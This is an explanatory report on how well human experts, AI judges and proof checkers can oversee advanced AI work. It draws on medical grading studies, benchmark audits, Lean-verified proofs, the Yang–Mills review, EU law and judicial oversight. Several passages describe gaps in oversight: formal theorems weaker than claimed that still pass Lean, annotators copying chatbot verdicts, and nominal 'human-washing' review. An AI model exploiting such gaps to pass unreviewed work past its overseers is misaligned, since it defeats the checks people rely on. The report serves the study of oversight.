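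The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most on psychosis, suicide and self-harm, and least on attention-deficit disorder. Their scores on suicide differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 on attention-deficit disorder. This difference is modest but probably not due to chance.

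Interviews after the ratings suggested why the experts disagreed. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and never seek help. Expert C thought the right response depended on the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI could not know, so it should state plainly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and Expert C gave 92% of the responses a 2 for boundaries, including 96% of those to which Expert A gave a 4.

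One psychiatrist gave the response a 4, considering it adequate because it recommended professional help. The other gave it a 2, considering it inadequate because it lacked a disclaimer. The average of 3 suggests a mediocre response, which neither psychiatrist thought it was, and hides the reason for the low score. Separate scores would show a developer that adding the disclaimer might satisfy both.

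The evidence for a clash of principles is strongest on boundaries, where the scores follow the stated standards closely. Elsewhere, the evidence depends more on what three people said about their own reasoning. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement could be ordinary inconsistency. The harm scores are also hard to interpret because the paper says 5 is the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as indicating greater harm.

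### Physicians on HealthBench

HealthBench, a test of AI health advice that OpenAI published in 2025, provides a much larger set of expert judgements. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an AI answer met a particular written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They judged that the criterion was met 77% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement was a little under 0.4.

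In HealthBench, differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Ignoring the seven most unusual physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So HealthBench shows little sign of the consistently lenient and strict graders in the psychiatry study. One reason may be that its physicians answered yes or no to a specific criterion instead of scoring a broad quality such as empathy. Most of the variation, 82%, depended on the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the subject of the conversation explained it.

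AI graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. The usual measure here is F1, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026), which tests medical language models, reports 0.698 for Gemma-4-31B, a newer open model, and 0.672 for the physicians.

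Two graders that agree with physicians equally well can still give different marks. When Gemma graded answers from one of OpenAI's models, it gave an overall score 6.9 points higher than the one OpenAI published, and a score 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation, which the comparison with physicians left out because it covered only criteria shared by many conversations.

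A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, relies more on such individual criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which an AI answers a clinician, each with a marking scheme written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms doctors who have unlimited time and web access. If that result was based on physicians' criteria, the physicians who wrote them could recognise answers that were better than those their colleagues could write.

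### Professionals grading finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work such as legal documents, spreadsheets and engineering designs from 44 occupations. Professionals compared an AI's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than annotators usually get.

A grader's verdict *H* was 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was

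agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The professionals scored 70.8%, or at best about 0.42 after correction for chance. An AI grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time.

Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. In HealthBench, physicians likewise agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the same physicians' votes, which accounts for part of that pattern, but a smaller effect remained when they left out the vote in question. If the pattern holds, experts will agree less as AI work approaches their own standard. They might agree more again once it is plainly better, if they can still recognise that.

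### Wrong answers in tests that experts wrote

Experts' reference answers can be unreliable even in physics or mathematics, where most questions have a single solution. Audits of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in many fields, have found a great many errors.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) approved only 668 of the questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, in some cases because experts could not agree. Many repairs corrected only notation or an explanation, but where the answer itself was at fault, it was usually just wrong. For example, one question concerned a technique in which one AI model drafts text and a second decides how much of it to accept, and asked what happens when both are the same model. The original answer was that the acceptance rate would be below 1 because of small numerical differences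 in the hardware, but in theory the rate is exactly 1.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Yale, found an even higher rate of errors by looking only at questions that an AI had failed. Physicists checked 98 of the exam's physics questions where every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. The question or the reference answer was defective in 86 cases, the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer in four, and the model was at fault in the other eight. Across six physics tests, the model was at fault in 19 of 308 cases.

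After the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the exam's physics questions rose from 47.3% (about 96 of 202) to 78.7% (about 91 of 116). Nearly all of the rise came from removing questions. The physicists had not checked the questions that the model answered correctly, and some of those may also be defective.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible, a rate that doesn't depend on which questions a model failed. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue depended on a maximum number of load cycles, which engineers may set at either one million or ten million.

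Errors seem to be most common in the hardest questions. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, experts reviewed 40 questions that AI models had already answered. They found that 16 of the 20 questions that the fewest models got right needed changes or removal, compared with five of the 20 that every model got right. Experiments on superhuman oversight need hard questions, so overseers may often lose marks for correct judgments because the reference answer is wrong.

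### A written standard that an AI judge can apply

Experts can agree much better if they work out their standard in advance. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, tested this on AI answers about the news. They interviewed senior specialists about how they judged particular answers, turned the recurring steps into written rules, and revised the rules where people applied them differently. Two experts who had not helped write the rules then labelled new examples separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers then built an AI judge to reproduce the settled labels.

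The table shows results on examples the researchers set aside for testing. They aimed for chance-corrected agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of at least 0.67.

| What they judged | Agreement between two experts (alpha) | AI judge against the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, in six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
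| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These results show that experts can pass on a standard to other experts and to a machine. That could save experts a lot of time, because a small panel could set the rules and an AI could apply them to millions of answers.

These results don't show that the standard is correct. Under the neutrality rules, for instance, an AI that argues one side because the user asked it to counts as neutral, and an AI that refuses does not. Another panel could reasonably decide the opposite, and an AI judge might reproduce that panel's labels just as well. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that equally qualified experts might have set different targets. They have not yet validated their rules for factual accuracy, where a mistaken standard would be easiest to expose.

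They also compared their judge with two AI coding agents that had to invent their own scales for source quality. The judge's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 after correction for chance, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents. But nobody had told the agents what the experts counted as a bad source, so their low scores may reflect different definitions as well as worse judgement.

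### Which disagreements can be removed

Some experts disagree because they lack information and make different assumptions about what is missing. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where medical knowledge itself was uncertain, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should mention the uncertainty. Giving overseers a heart patient's latest kidney results might therefore help more than hiring better cardiologists. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

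Time and discussion help experts correct slips. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where mathematicians wrote questions to test AI models. Several found mistakes in their own questions when they had to write out the solution, and others did so when colleagues could see and discuss everything. Many also revised their questions after reading the models' replies, so an AI can help correct the experts' reference answers.

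A clearer question or rubric removes disagreement about terms. One question that Ansari and colleagues repaired asked for the energy of a magnetic system but did not specify which of two common conventions to use. The two conventions give answers that differ by a factor of four. Specialists who graded eye photographs also settled many disputes by making their definitions more precise.

An expert may also disagree with their own earlier verdict. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast samples in which pathologists repeated their diagnosis of borderline cases only 53% of the time. Averaging several verdicts reduces this kind of error without discussion.

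The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries is different because more information would not settle it. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would help either, since someone would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. A stricter rubric could make the scores agree. For example, Experts A and C could both apply a rule that allowed a 4 only if the AI disclosed that it was an AI. But they would still disagree about whether the rule was good, and their scores would reflect the choice of whoever wrote the rubric.

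Developers could find out which kind of disagreement they face by asking each expert to write down their standard first, as Jafari and colleagues recommend, and then having the experts grade some answers by one another's standards. If their scores now match, the dispute is about which standard to use, and the developer can choose one openly or keep the scores separate. If the scores still differ, the experts are probably seeing different things in the answers or applying the standards inconsistently, and discussion or more graders may help.

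### Do experts catch serious errors that lay people miss?

Experts who disagree about borderline answers might still all reject a dangerous one. An approver's main job is to reject dangerous answers, so low agreement between experts alone would not justify replacing them with crowdworkers. Experts agree more on clearly bad health answers, which fits this view.

The psychiatry study seems to contradict this, since its experts disagreed most about suicide and psychosis. But their average scores were between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, which suggests that few of the responses were terrible. The researchers did not plant any dangerous responses, so nobody knows whether all three psychiatrists would have caught one.

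There is better evidence that lay people trust poor medical answers. In Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, four physicians rated the accuracy of answers from an early language model. About 300 members of the public then took part in experiments with these answers and answers from doctors. Participants found the AI answers that the physicians had rated less accurate about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow their advice. In one example, someone asks whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor says no and that the usual treatment is a drainage tube, while the AI says the surgery might help.

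The experiment was not a test of catching serious errors, because the researchers classed an answer as inaccurate even if one physician had approved it and the other three had said "maybe". Participants also rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, so they may have had some ability to tell good answers from bad. Since the physicians' ratings defined accuracy, the experiment could not reveal errors that the physicians had missed.

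A smaller study of newer models, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same. Five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three AI models to 30 patients' questions. The lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally. However, they rated trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness, while the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

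Physicians and AI judges also notice different problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared their reviews of the same 100 AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians found errors in 57 messages, and two AI judges found errors in 43 and 36. The physicians recorded more errors of clinical reasoning, many of them about how a clinic should handle a request, and at most half as many communication problems. Some of the physicians' extra findings could be false alarms because there was no independent check, but a clinic's procedures are something a person learns by working there.

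A fair test would give experts and lay people the same specialist answers, some with known serious errors inserted, and the same time and tools. Several specialists would have to agree on the inserted errors beforehand. The test should count false alarms as well as errors caught, because someone who rejects every answer will never miss a dangerous one.

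## Who checks advanced AI in practice

Developers have to hire overseers without waiting for the results of such a test. Since 2025, some have shifted from general crowdworkers towards specialists.

### Paying for specialists

In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had laid off about 500 of the people who labelled data for its chatbot, Grok, most of them generalists. xAI said it would concentrate on specialist "AI tutors" in fields such as science, finance and medicine, and increase their number tenfold. A month later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, said that its 30,000 or so experts earned over $85 an hour on average and over $1.5 million a day in total. That averages about 35 minutes of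 paid work per person per day, so it must be a side job for most of them.

A banker paid $150 an hour costs as much as ten of the crowdworkers in Shi and colleagues' study. If they all work equally fast, one answer from the banker costs as much as ten from crowdworkers. At that ratio, one cardiologist was more accurate than ten crowdworkers on a single answer.

Hiring decisions are weak evidence that specialists are that much better. Developers may have stopped buying simple labels because AI could produce them, and much of the specialists' work is writing problems, model answers and marking schemes. Mercor also has a commercial interest in the idea that AI developers need experts.

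Some annotators pass the work to an AI. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers, then estimated from the summaries and keystroke records that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. This was a small study of a writing task, done when chatbots were new. Annotators who choose between two answers could hand over the work at least as easily, and would leave less text to analyse for signs of AI use.

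Suppose that 40% of annotators copy the verdict of the same chatbot. In a panel of three random annotators, the chance that at least two have done so is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35

About a third of the panel's verdicts would come from the chatbot, and the developer would record them as human judgements. Higher pay doesn't remove the temptation to use a chatbot, since a specialist working by the hour from home can consult one as easily as anyone else.

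### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers with new results by its AI models. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman from Proofs and Prompts, cites OpenAI's figure of three hours' work per result on average. A committee of specialists that needed only a week for each paper would take almost fourteen years to review them all.

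Software can do part of the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer. In Lean, the best-known program for this, a mathematician or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what came before.

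Checking a proof in Lean catches slips that a tired reader misses. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena, reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers. None of the three came with Lean code.

Lean itself can have faults, and its developers recently fixed one that affected its soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. One protection is to run several checkers written by different people. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this in November for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independently written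 checkers accepted the whole proof, one in under half an hour.

The members of this panel are programs whose developers are unlikely to have made the same programming mistake, so the programs should be far more independent than nine language models trained on similar data. Sutherland used an AI agent, Claude Code, to run the checks, but that matters little because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat them.

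Finding such a computer can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He couldn't confirm that the code compiled until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Depending on the developer's equipment makes an outside checker less independent, even if nobody has done anything wrong.

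### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean checks the theorem in the code, which may differ from the theorem in the announcement. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean code appear to state this, but Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

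A false statement has no valid proof, so this mistake would come to light when someone tried to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have trusted the wrong result.

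Someone who knows both Lean and the subject can usually compare the two statements quickly, but this is much harder when the statement depends on long definitions. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake that would make the statement false, but it would not reveal a mistake that left the statement true but too easy to prove.

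Checking AI-written proofs in Lean takes a narrower skill than writing them. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes all their code, because a certificate from Lean shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. A few weeks of learning to read Lean might therefore help a specialist more than years of further study in their subject, though nobody seems to have measured this.

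People also have to compare the formal proof with the written one. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the translation, so it may repair or replace a faulty step. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and reports that the formal proof doesn't correspond to the written one. This doesn't count against the formal proof, but readers of the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked the steps they are reading.

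Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop, which no program can solve in every case. The result suggests that mathematicians won't be able to rely on software to make this comparison with a complete guarantee of correctness. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI translators make mistakes on real papers.

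Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified, but in the essay for Proofs and Prompts he calls this basically an appeal to authority. By a stricter standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. The authority of several independent checkers is probably enough for a developer who only needs to know whether a result is correct, but it is not enough for someone who must explain the result or use it to decide what to do next.

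### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the material to five outside experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross (chair), Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof alone ran to 1,147 pages.

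The committee did not need to follow every step of the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described two tasks: checking that the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal version agreed with the informal one. Six days later they announced that they were putting the proof online, according to *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (Lausson, 2026).

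The first task turned up a problem. Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. More checking by Lean would not have revealed the gap, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Proof checkers don't check attribution, so finding the omission takes someone who knows the literature well enough to recognise an old idea in unfamiliar code.

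This is good evidence that domain experts can oversee work they might never have produced themselves. One of the five, Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the problem with Edward Witten, so his view on whether a theorem is the one physicists wanted is close to a reference answer.

The case is much weaker evidence about who else could have done the job. Nobody gave the same files to a group of mathematicians from other fields, or to an AI system with instructions to look for weak statements. The committee published joint statements, so we also can't tell how many of its five members noticed the gap. Researchers could test different kinds of overseers by secretly weakening some of a set of correct formal theorems and counting how many of the changes each kind catches. Because the researchers would know which theorems they had changed, they could score the results reliably, which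 is rarely possible for work this advanced.

The committee's most controversial decision was to keep the proof private while assessing it, which frustrated many mathematicians. Douglas and colleagues defend a short, fixed delay so that the public receives a result together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But they concluded that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't set it, and that physicists should discuss it openly first. In the meantime, they released the rest of the material OpenAI had sent them, marked it as unassessed, and listed the problems they knew of. They plan to recruit more experts but cannot promise to review every proof they receive. If a problem this famous strains the supply of qualified reviewers, proofs of less famous ones may get no expert review.

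### Physics problems with no proof checker

Most research has no proof checker like Lean, so experts have to judge the reasoning as well as the question. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, tested AI on 50 problems that other physicists had solved but never published. Each would take a leading specialist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them when checked against the physicists' answers.

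Raju and his colleagues then showed the model the human solutions to the problems it had apparently failed and asked where it had gone wrong. The model replied that the physicists had made the mistakes. It was right in nearly every case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. About five of the 50 reference answers must therefore have been wrong, although the physicists who wrote them had chosen problems they knew well. One of those physicists, Andreas Karch, now gives the model one of his old papers every day to look for errors.

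The physicists had missed their own mistakes but could recognise them once the model pointed them out. This is encouraging for expert oversight, because checking a specific objection takes much less skill than finding it. The physicists could check the model's objections because they could redo the disputed calculations. The method becomes less safe as the disputed step gets harder to redo. A person who hears only the AI's defence of its own answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy experiment.

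A cardiologist who reviews an AI's advice on a heart patient's drugs can redo the dose calculation, but there is no formal definition of the right treatment for a computer to check against. Physicists can at least test a theory with experiments, which they need because a proof that the theory is mathematically consistent does not show that nature follows it.

### What European law requires

Legislators have begun to specify who may oversee AI. The European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including some used in hiring, education, policing and the courts. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system must be designed so that these people can understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it.

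The Act doesn't specify a qualification or a test of competence. A hospital could argue that competence means a medical degree, a week's training on the system, or a good record of catching its mistakes, and each of these standards would select quite different people.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

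The second check helps only if the two people make different mistakes, and the same blurred photograph could mislead both. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of them. The rule also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each verifier independently rejects 10% of true matches, the pair will confirm only 81% of them. That is a sensible trade-off when a mistake could put an innocent person in jail.

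These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including in biometric identification and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. There is no record yet of how regulators or courts interpret "competence".

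### Judges as overseers

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) examines what happens when judges oversee AI systems that advise courts on sentences or bail. The judges review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. They have experience weighing evidence and giving reasons, and they have the authority to disagree with the system. But after considering their professional duties, skills, motives and biases, Banks concludes that overseeing such systems is too big a task for these judges alone, and proposes involving judges in oversight in a different way.

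Suppose a system wrongly rates 10% of defendants from one ethnic group as dangerous, and 5% of everyone else. A judge who sees 100 defendants from each group in a year would expect about ten such errors for the first group and five for the second. Even if the judge could identify every error, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 defendants from each group, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A court's statisticians could therefore find a bias that no judge, however skilled, could detect from their own cases alone.

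The same would be true of a cardiologist who approves one prescription at a time. Auditing the system is a different job from reviewing each case, and it requires access to many cases and some training in statistics. A court could still ask judges to decide which errors matter most and what the audit should look for, since those questions depend on legal values.

### Reviewers who make a decision look fair

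*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) gives little reason to expect that public objections to careless overseers will lead institutions to choose careful ones. In two experiments, a total of 7,651 people rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions were made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had consulted the algorithm's recommendation first.

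People tend to see decisions by a machine as less fair than decisions by a human judge. Adding a human reviewer, even one who barely examined the machine's recommendation, removed this difference among white and conservative participants but only reduced it among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem legitimate. Participants rated how fair the procedures seemed, so the experiments don't show whether minimal review improves decisions. Other evidence suggests it may not, since people who see an AI's verdict often accept it even when it is wrong. A court could then gain nearly all the public approval that comes with human oversight even if its reviewers changed almost nothing.

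The participants were also judging decisions about other people, and a defendant who learned that a judge had spent thirty seconds on the file might feel differently. So might the public after a well-publicised mistake. Still, an institution that wants to save money can appoint a cheap reviewer, give that person almost no time, and have little to fear from public opinion. Regulators could make this harder by requiring institutions to plant known errors among the recommendations and publish how many the reviewers catch.
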